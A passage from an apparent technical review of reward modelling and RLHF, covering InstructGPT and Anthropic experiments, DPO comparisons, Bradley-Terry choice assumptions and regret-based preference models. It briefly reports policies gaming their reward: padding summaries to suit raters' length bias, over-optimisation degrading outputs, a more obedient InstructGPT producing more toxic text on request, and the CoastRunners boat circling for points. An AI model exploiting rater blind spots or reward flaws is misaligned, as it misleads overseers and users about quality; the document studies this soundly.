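It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reward modelling itself. Contractors trained and supervised by the researchers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, whereas the demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Some of the gain may therefore come from the contractors' careful work, which might have improved supervised fine-tuning too.

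### Following instructions and holding a conversation

Ouyang and colleagues' test of InstructGPT came closer to a fair comparison, because the same team of contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. Contractors judged the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. In 85 per cent of comparisons, they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

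GPT-3 is a weak baseline, however, since nobody had trained it to follow instructions. The better baseline is the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat about 73 per cent of the time. Their training data still differed, as InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as the demonstrations.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The baseline was a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if its prompt contained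 examples of a good assistant, but not trained on demonstrations by the crowdworkers.

Crowdworkers who chatted with two models at once also preferred the models trained with human feedback to the baseline. Models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The final model's responses beat those of professional writers, hired to write as an ideal assistant would, 57 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this result probably does not represent performance on real tasks, and that nobody had tried to make the model fail.

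They also ran a controlled test of when to collect comparisons. They trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set covered only responses from the baseline model, while the other included responses from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second set. This fits the finding from Pong that a reward model needs fresh judgements as the policy's behaviour changes.

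### What a win with raters shows

The three language-model experiments relied mainly on judges from the same pool as the people who had supplied the comparisons, or from a very similar one, so a win may not mean the responses are better. If both groups share a weakness, such as a liking for long answers or a habit of not checking facts, the reward model learns it, the policy's responses come to suit it, and the judges count those responses as an improvement.

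A win on new prompts shows that the method gives raters more of what they like, which is an achievement. But raters can approve of responses that are inaccurate or unsafe.

In the summarisation experiments, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. When the researchers controlled for length, the largest model's win rate against the posters' own summaries fell from 70 to 65 per cent. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. Whether a longer summary is better depends on the reader's purpose, so this part of the gain may reflect the raters' taste more than quality.

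Accuracy is a more serious problem. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. They found that the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, even though a dead link is about as easy to detect as any falsehood. InstructGPT gave a fluent but wrong answer when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It said there were many theories and described several, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

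Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed the problem by changing the instructions. Raters put helpfulness first during training, but were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This made the evaluation a somewhat harder test, although raters could only mark down the falsehoods they noticed.

Contractors who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as the original raters. Ouyang and colleagues then divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of raters in the group left out with 69.6 per cent. InstructGPT had evidently not just learned the quirks of particular individuals. But the contractors who supplied no training data came from the same vendors and did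 the same job as the original raters, so they may well have shared their blind spots.

### Results on truthfulness and toxicity

Some measures depend less on whether raters like a response. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
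| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Invented information (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In an automatic evaluation of the largest models, GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25 per cent of the time, the supervised model 27 per cent, and InstructGPT, which was also trained with a reward model, 69 per cent. This is the best result for the reward model, because supervised fine-tuning alone brought little improvement.

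But the size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT's figure dropped to 32 per cent. With the same prompt, the supervised model's answers were truthful 85 per cent of the time but both truthful and informative only 21 per cent of the time, which suggests that it mostly declined to answer.

The figures for invented information are less favourable. Raters checked whether responses to tasks such as summarising a text contained anything that was not in the text. InstructGPT invented information less than half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues' paper reports a similar difference from GPT-3, with rates of 21 per cent for InstructGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-3. On this measure, optimising for the raters' approval undid some of what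 the demonstrations had achieved. The supervised model may have invented less because its responses were shorter or less ambitious, but a user who needs a faithful summary would still have reason to prefer it.

Nearly all the reduction in toxicity also came from supervised fine-tuning, and it appeared only when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful response. Without that request, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. When asked for biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.400 for toxicity, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. The model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

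Bai and colleagues also found gains on TruthfulQA, which were greater for larger models, but they did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which do not measure safety, their larger models generally did better after the training and their smaller ones did worse. The larger models' results were good news for developers who feared that training for helpfulness and harmlessness would make models less capable.

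### Comparisons with simpler methods

By 2026 developers had simpler options than full RLHF. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune, and as a standard alternative for models whose weights are public. DPO needs the same human comparisons as RLHF but can use much less computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics chip to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with RLHF. For the largest InstructGPT, the final stage took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, though still less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3's original training had used.

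The benefit of the extra stage seems to depend on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares several methods on HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues' work, starting from Qwen and Gemma models that already followed instructions. "Direct reward" appears to mean optimising the policy against a reward score, and PARED is the paper's own method. The figures are win rates against the original model, excluding ties.

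| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen beat the original model 79 per cent of the time, but its win rate was lower after a further stage of direct reward. For Gemma, supervised fine-tuning made no difference, and direct reward produced by far the largest gains. DPO without supervised fine-tuning first helped neither model. These comparisons are rough because each method was compared only with the original model, not with the other methods, and ties were common. For Gemma, 507 of the 800 comparisons between DPO alone and the original model were ties.

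*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled study, which tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and found that none reliably beat the original. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, a relative of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, outperformed DPO by 8.9 percentage points. But the ranking of methods changed with model size, so this lead may not hold for larger models. The lead is also stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than for reward models, since such algorithms can equally well use a programmed check of the answer as their reward.

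Earlier results also conflict. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites figures in which DPO beat PPO by 0.72 to 0.53 on writing film reviews with a given sentiment, and by −0.20 to −0.26 on summarising Reddit posts. These are reward scores, so they do not show which outputs people would prefer. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the presence of a reward model, so a single comparison of "RLHF" with "DPO" cannot settle whether reward models help.

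A reward model is most likely to be worth training when the policy will write responses unlike those in the existing comparisons. The model can score these new responses too, although *DDO-RM* (2026) cautions that these scores are noisy. A reward model is less useful when good demonstrations are easy to obtain, as the Qwen results suggest, or when a developer has a fixed set of comparisons and no plans to collect more. Trying supervised fine-tuning and DPO first seems sensible, because they need few resources and provide a baseline for the reward model to beat.

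### What the experiments say about the two assumptions

Leike and colleagues assumed that a reward model could learn users' intentions with sufficient accuracy. Only the experiments with robots and games tested this directly, because the others had no record of the intention that was independent of the raters. The assumption held up well for the robots and less consistently for the games, and in both cases the intention was simple enough to express in a short program. The language experiments support a weaker claim, that reward models learn enough about raters' approval to improve a policy's responses to new prompts. But Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising too hard against their reward model made the summaries worse.

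The other assumption was that judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The 2025 survey uses this to explain why RLHF can surpass the demonstrations it starts from. InstructGPT's wins over the supervised model fit that explanation, as do the summaries that raters preferred to the posters' own. But neither experiment devoted equal human effort to demonstrations and comparisons, so neither measured how much easier judging is.

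The tasks should also have been easy to judge. A two-second clip or a 48-token summary takes little time to assess, and most of the conversations needed no special expertise. Even so, crowdworkers overlooked broken links they could have checked with a click. None of the four experiments tested the method on work that raters could not assess unaided.

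## What does the training assume about how people choose?

The Bradley-Terry model would still return scores if raters chose at random, so whether the scores measure what people value depends on how people choose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the papers which popularised RLHF did not spell out what the model assumes about those choices.

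### Where the choice rule comes from

Statisticians have long used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank players and sports teams by their results. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce applied it to human choices in the late 1950s, proposing that people choose an option with a probability proportional to its value. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, people would choose A three times out of four. A reward model's score is the logarithm of this value, so the scores of A and B differ by log 3, or about 1.1.

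Random utility theory also leads to this formula. It assumes that people always pick the response that seems better to them at the time, and that how good a response seems is its real value plus a random error. A rater therefore picks the response with the lower real value only when the errors outweigh the difference in value. The formula is the same whether the error comes from one rater's passing mood or from differences in taste between raters. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the chance of choosing A over B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). Economists call this the logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes reward model training as a standard way of estimating one.

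Louis Thurstone, another psychologist, had proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed errors. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version, Bradley-Terry, is used because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. The two models make similar predictions when choices are close, but their predictions differ when one option is strongly preferred. If people choose A over B 95 per cent of the time, and B over C just as often, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose C over A about once in 360 choices, while Thurstone's predicts about once in 2,000.

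### The assumptions one by one

The training assumes that each response has a single value on a single scale. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. For clips of behaviour, developers must also decide whether the value is the reward earned during the clip (its partial return) or how far the behaviour fell short of the best available (its regret).

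Transitivity can fail when people care about several things at once. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. The rater therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. It then predicts a 50 per cent chance for each response in every pair, although the rater always makes the same choice.

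The training assumes that raters' errors follow the logistic curve, so the error rate falls towards zero as the gap in value between two responses grows. But raters also press the wrong button or misread the instructions. If they do so 5 per cent of the time however obvious the answer is, they will pick a good response over a poor one 95 per cent of the time, and over a terrible one just as often. The formula then gives a gap of 2.9 for both pairs, although the terrible response is worse. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers to deal with errors of this kind.

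The formula also assumes that how often raters make mistakes depends only on the gap in value between two responses, not on how hard they are to compare. Two short answers might differ in one well-known date, while two long legal memos differ in a subtle point that matters just as much. If raters pick the better answer 95 per cent of the time and the better memo 60 per cent, the formula gives the answers a gap of 2.9 and the memos a gap of 0.4.

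The training assumes that how often people choose one option over another doesn't depend on what else is on offer, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing a person's favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each win half the time. Adding "feline" to the list should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" with its half. But the formula for longer lists divides exp(r), where r is an option's score, by the total of exp(r) for all options, so three equal scores give "dog" only a third.

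A reward model can give higher scores to the kind of answer fewer people prefer, because similar answers split the choices of the people who like them. Xu and colleagues used questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, each with one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller answers from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred the fuller kind, the reward model scored the concise answers higher. If 70 per cent of people prefer the fuller kind, for example, the three fuller answers get about 23 per cent of the choices each, while the concise one gets 30 per cent.

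Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs, though it can still appear. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment with simulated preferences in which the trained policy chose option B over option R, as the majority did. When the researchers added a third option, G, the policy almost always chose R. This can happen because the fitted scores rank options by their total wins when every pair appears equally often. Suppose B beats R 55 per cent of the time and G 60 per cent of the time, while R beats G 95 per cent of the time. R wins more overall and gets the higher score, although most people prefer B to R.

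The training assumes that all raters share one scale and that any disagreement between them is random error. If 60 per cent of raters always want short answers and 40 per cent always want long ones, the formula scores short answers 0.4 higher, which represents a mild preference that none of the raters has.

The training assumes that raters can recognise what matters in a response. A rater who does not realise that a legal citation is invented may prefer the response that contains it.

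Finally, the training assumes that people's values stay the same while developers collect comparisons and train the policy. A rater may enjoy a joke at first but be tired of it after many repetitions, by which time the policy has learned to tell it.

### A prediction that people can contradict

These assumptions lead to a precise prediction about transitivity. Suppose people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B over C equally often. Each gap in score is log 3, so the gap between A and C must be twice that, or about 2.2. The odds multiply to 9 to 1, and people must choose A over C 90 per cent of the time. (Thurstone's model requires 91.)

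Real raters might not do this. If half of them read carefully and always pick the better response while the other half guess, they will choose A over C only 75 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the other two pairs. The table shows how this affects the fit.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Fit without any A–C comparisons | 75% | 75% | 90% |
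| Fit to equal numbers of all three pairs | 68% | 68% | 82% |

With all three pairs in the data, the best fit is a compromise that predicts the wrong choice rate for every pair. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fault is in the formula. The scores are still in the correct order, but the gap between A and C depends on which pairs the developers collected. It is 2.2 without any A–C comparisons, 1.5 with all three pairs, and 1.1 with A–C comparisons alone. If the starting policy gives A and C equally often and β is 0.5, the best policy will give A 81, 21 or 9 times as often as C, respectively.

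When choices depart further from the formula, even the direction of a preference can become unclear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, *a* to *d*. People prefer *b* to *d* 98 per cent of the time and *d* to *c* 94 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts that they will almost always prefer *b* to *c*. Instead, they prefer *c* to *b* 64 per cent of the time. The average log-odds across pairs favour *a* and *b* as a group over *c* and *d*, but the best-fitting scores favour *c* and *d*. A developer who checked the raw comparisons for a bias could therefore be wrong about which group the reward model would favour.

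### Frequency stands in for strength

The formula infers how much better a response is from how often people choose it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of two flawed responses, one with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerously wrong medical advice. If raters reject each of them 99 per cent of the time in favour of a sound version, the formula gives both sound versions the same lead in reward, log 99 or about 4.6. Raters agree about the spelling mistake because it is easy to see, and their agreement doesn't show how much the mistake matters.

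Most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so they don't show how often raters would prefer one response to the other. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from how raters chose between similar responses.

The strength of a preference matters because training often improves the policy on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that 27 per cent ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. They also proved that no algorithm can always find the best available policy if it learns only which response won each comparison. For example, if one policy avoids a grave medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers, the second would have more wins in the data. The theorem only rules out an algorithm that succeeds for every possible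 set of preferences, so it doesn't show how often algorithms miss the best policy in practice.

One study asked five raters how much they would pay to get the better response, for more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical, and naming an amount took the raters roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing. A version of DPO trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than ordinary DPO. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since ordinary DPO was not trained on amounts.

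Whitfill and Slocum also count the amounts as evidence against logistic errors, because the distribution of the amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic one. That inference seems doubtful, because the Bradley-Terry model describes how choices vary when the gap in value is fixed and doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

### How much harm a wrong choice model can do

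No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for rewards learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. They measured the choice model's error as the KL divergence between people's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts. They measured the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

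Hong and colleagues began with a pessimistic result. For any problem with a continuous range of actions, any dataset and any limit on the choice model's error, however small, they can construct a person who stays within that limit in every situation, but whose inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. In their example, people with a certain goal give one tiny band of actions a billion times its normal weight. The choice model is still nearly right overall because the band is so narrow, but the data come from inside that band.

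Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and proved a more reassuring result for behaviour that satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the choice model,

where c measures how strongly the logarithm of the choice probabilities curves as the reward parameters change. Halving the choice model's error then halves the bound on the reward error. Roughly speaking, the condition excludes people whose preferences reverse for no good reason. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better.

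Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. But in their simulations, small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward, whether the simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a lunar landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred reward improved steadily as the choice model came closer to how these players behaved.

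These tests were much simpler than training a chatbot, because the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The Bradley-Terry loss has the curvature the bound requires as a function of the scores, provided the gaps between them are not too large, but not as a function of a neural network's weights, so the bound doesn't directly cover reward models for language. The result is better evidence that improving the choice model is worthwhile than that any particular reward model is accurate.

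Hong and colleagues also assumed that the right choice model would be enough to identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered the case where nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe a person as a set of values plus a "planner", which turns values into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, which could come from someone who pursues their values competently, someone with exactly the opposite values who gets everything wrong, or someone who values nothing and acts by reflex.

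Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not help to separate a person's values from their planner, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Two minus signs are enough to turn a theory of a competent person into a theory of a perverse one, who has the opposite values and acts against them, so the two theories are about equally simple. A theory on which people value exactly what they do is close to the simplest possible. A sensible theory is probably more complicated, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

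When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the response people choose more often is the one they value more. This reasonably rules out raters who deliberately choose what they value less, but it also treats every consistent bias as a value. If raters favour longer summaries, their comparisons cannot show whether they want more detail or mistake length for quality.

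Asking raters what they value would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. They do not regard this as hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must share some of these assumptions.

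### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models don't need much of this precision. A reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because if its scores are any increasing function of the true values, the highest-scoring response is still the best one. For the model to learn this ranking, they assume that raters pick the better response at least half the time and become more reliable, at whatever rate, as the gap in value widens.

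This is a strong defence of best-of-n, which keeps the top response and ignores its margin. In the example where raters chose A over C only 75 per cent of the time, the fitted gaps were wrong but best-of-n would still pick A. The defence does not work when preferences are circular, because there is then no right order to learn, or when a bias leads most raters to pick the worse response.

The experiments behind the argument come from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of the same paper. Across more than 12,000 runs, the Bradley-Terry loss did better than ordinary classifiers only when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. But Sun and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters and added logistic errors to the labels, so the simulated choices fit the assumption in dispute. They also tested the results only with best-of-n,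 where only the order of the responses matters.

Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so it needs more than the right order of responses. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best response half the time and the worst half the time averages 1.5, which is higher than the 1 it would get by always giving the middle response. If the scores are 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same, but always giving the middle response now has the higher average, 2 against 1.5.

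The KL penalty also makes the size of the gaps between scores matter, because the best policy weights each response by exp(r/β). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that beat a reference response 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference. But the scores differ by 2.3, so with β at 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. The paper suggests replacing each score with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which keeps the responses in the same order but reduces the factor of ten to about 1.01.

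Developers who add up the scores of several reward models, say for helpfulness and harmlessness, also need the gaps between scores to be meaningful. One response might beat the reference 90 per cent of the time on both counts, and another 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their total scores are the same because the second response's excellent result on one count offsets its mediocre result on the other. With the transformed scores, training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. In experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, training on transformed scores produced models that were better at being both helpful and harmless.

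The gaps between a reward model's scores also affect how fast a policy trains. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model which ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely responses nearly equal scores. An almost completely inaccurate reward model can even raise the true reward faster than this accurate one. The effect was milder in their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, where a proxy reward with more spread-out scores sometimes worked better than the gold reward.

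Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, takes a middle position between assuming the logistic curve and recovering only the order of the responses. Training with a fixed limit on divergence requires the reward gaps to be in the right proportions, but the curve need not be specified in advance. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so enough comparisons among three or more responses can reveal the curve's shape. If people choose A over B and B over C 75 per cent of the time but A over C 80 per cent of the time, a developer could conclude that doubling the gap raises the rate from 75 to 80 per cent, rather than to the 90 per cent that the logistic curve would give.

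Kallus developed three training methods based on this idea and tested them on artificial data and a small language-model task as a proof of concept. The methods still assume that each response has one underlying value and that the error depends only on the gap between the two responses' values. They can therefore correct for the wrong curve, but not for circular preferences or for pairs that are unusually hard to compare.

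## Do people's comparisons fit these assumptions?

The clearest tests of how people choose come from simple games, because researchers can set the value of every outcome in advance and then see which rule predicts people's comparisons. Nobody knows the true values of chatbot responses, so researchers mostly run a more basic test of whether a person gives the same answer when shown the same material again. Both kinds of evidence concern individual raters, not whether raters agree with one another.

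### Judging rewards or judging decisions

A clip of a robot or a game contains many steps, so a choice model needs a rule for combining them into one value. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards in the clip (its partial return), and most later work did the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. They proposed a rule based on regret, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best decisions the agent could have made.

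In their example, an agent on a small grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each show two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. The agent walks towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other. If people judged by partial return, they would choose each clip half the time. When nothing happens by chance, regret is

regret = best total from the clip's start − (rewards in the clip + best total from the clip's end).

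Suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal, so the best possible total is −5. After two steps towards the goal, it has lost 2 and will lose at least 3 more, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. After two steps away, it has lost 2 and will lose at least 7 more, for a total of −9 and a regret of −5 − (−9) = 4. Knox and colleagues apply the usual logistic function to the difference in regret, which predicts that people will choose the clip of the agent moving towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

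Partial return can also favour behaviour that is about to go badly wrong. A clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall loses no reward if it ends just before the crash, so it has a higher partial return than a clip in which a car loses a little reward by scraping the wall but escapes. Partial return also rewards luck. Regret depends on a decision's expected outcome, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a poor decision by this measure, even in a clip where the ticket wins.

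Knox and colleagues tested both rules on people recruited online, using a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

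The regret rule predicted the comparisons better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving the clip that people chose a probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent, so neither rule predicted individual choices well. But people were clearly considering more than partial return, because among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to favour the clip that did more to improve the van's position. The game put the regret rule at some disadvantage, because the rule assumes that people recognise good decisions and the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to work out.

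The researchers then divided the comparisons into smaller sets, learned a reward function from each, and worked out the best policy for it. With about 180 comparisons or more, both rules always led to nearly optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret rule led to nearly optimal driving more often. In this game, the better choice model mainly reduced the number of comparisons needed. The study didn't test the logistic curve that both rules assume. Its participants also knew exactly what everything was worth, which raters of real behaviour usually don't.

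### How a constant can reverse the goal

With chatbots, adding a constant to every score is harmless because each prompt gets one response. In a task with many steps, the constant can change what the agent should do. Suppose the reward for every step in the grid rises by 2, so that each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. The two clips now total +2 instead of −2. Their difference is still zero, so the partial-return rule predicts the same choices as before, and no comparison of equally long clips can reveal the change. But an agent trained on the new reward will avoid the goal for as long as it can, because it stops earning points when it gets there.

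The regret rule does not have this problem. If the reward is altered so that every step earns a point, walking away from the goal is no longer a mistake. The regret rule then predicts different choices, so people's actual choices would be evidence against the altered reward. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons from people who choose by regret, the regret rule recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They also proved that the partial return rule cannot guarantee this, even with unlimited comparisons from people who choose by partial return.

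The problem arose in their own experiments, where the partial-return rule produced policies that did worse than moving at random without a second batch of comparisons collected solely to help it. Developers can avoid the problem by making every run the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, or by extending clips past the end of the task with zero-reward steps, which fixes the reward function's zero point.

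### Changing the raters instead of the model

If people's choices do not match the choice model, a developer can also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted people to keep the same goals but compare clips the way the algorithm assumed.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed people each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward function. In the second, they taught people to work out one of the two quantities and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better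 decision-making?" for regret.

| What the researchers did | Rule they aimed for | People in the group | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Trained people, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
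| Trained people, new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers worked for both rules. Training also changed people's choices within the same game. However, training them to use partial return made the learned reward worse, which the researchers attributed to partial return's inability to identify the reward function. People can therefore follow a choice model faithfully and still produce data that lead to a bad policy.

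The most practical test was whether training carries over, since a developer would have to train raters on one task and use them on another. After learning about regret in the delivery game, people compared clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. Their choices were no closer to the regret rule than untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and this group did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because even untrained people's choices fitted the regret rule better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return rule.

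Rewording the question is easy, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, including any luck. But the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

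Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by looking at graphs. Oddly, the learned reward improved in the spaceship game even though people's choices had not moved towards the regret rule. The experiments are good evidence that wording and training can change comparisons, but weaker evidence that a developer can steer them reliably.

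### From single responses to long tasks

For single chatbot responses, the choice between partial return and regret makes little practical difference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that developers usually treat each response as a complete task with one step. The training procedure is the same under both rules, but the reward model's score has a different meaning. It is the reward for the response under partial return, while under regret it measures how good the response is as a move in the conversation, including what the response may lead to later.

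Their 2023 paper also explains why the partial-return assumption often works when people really choose by regret. The fitted model then gives the best action in each situation a value of 0 and every worse action a negative value. An agent that maximises the sum of these values will choose the best action every time, so it behaves correctly even though the developer has misunderstood what the numbers mean.

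This holds exactly only if the learned values contain no errors. Small errors can make the values in a loop, a sequence of moves that ends where it began, add up to slightly more than zero. The agent can then repeat the loop for ever, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept circling its lagoon. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish the task even when it would do better to continue. In 1,080 simulations, the 2023 study compared agents that added up the learned values with agents that took the highest-valued action each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

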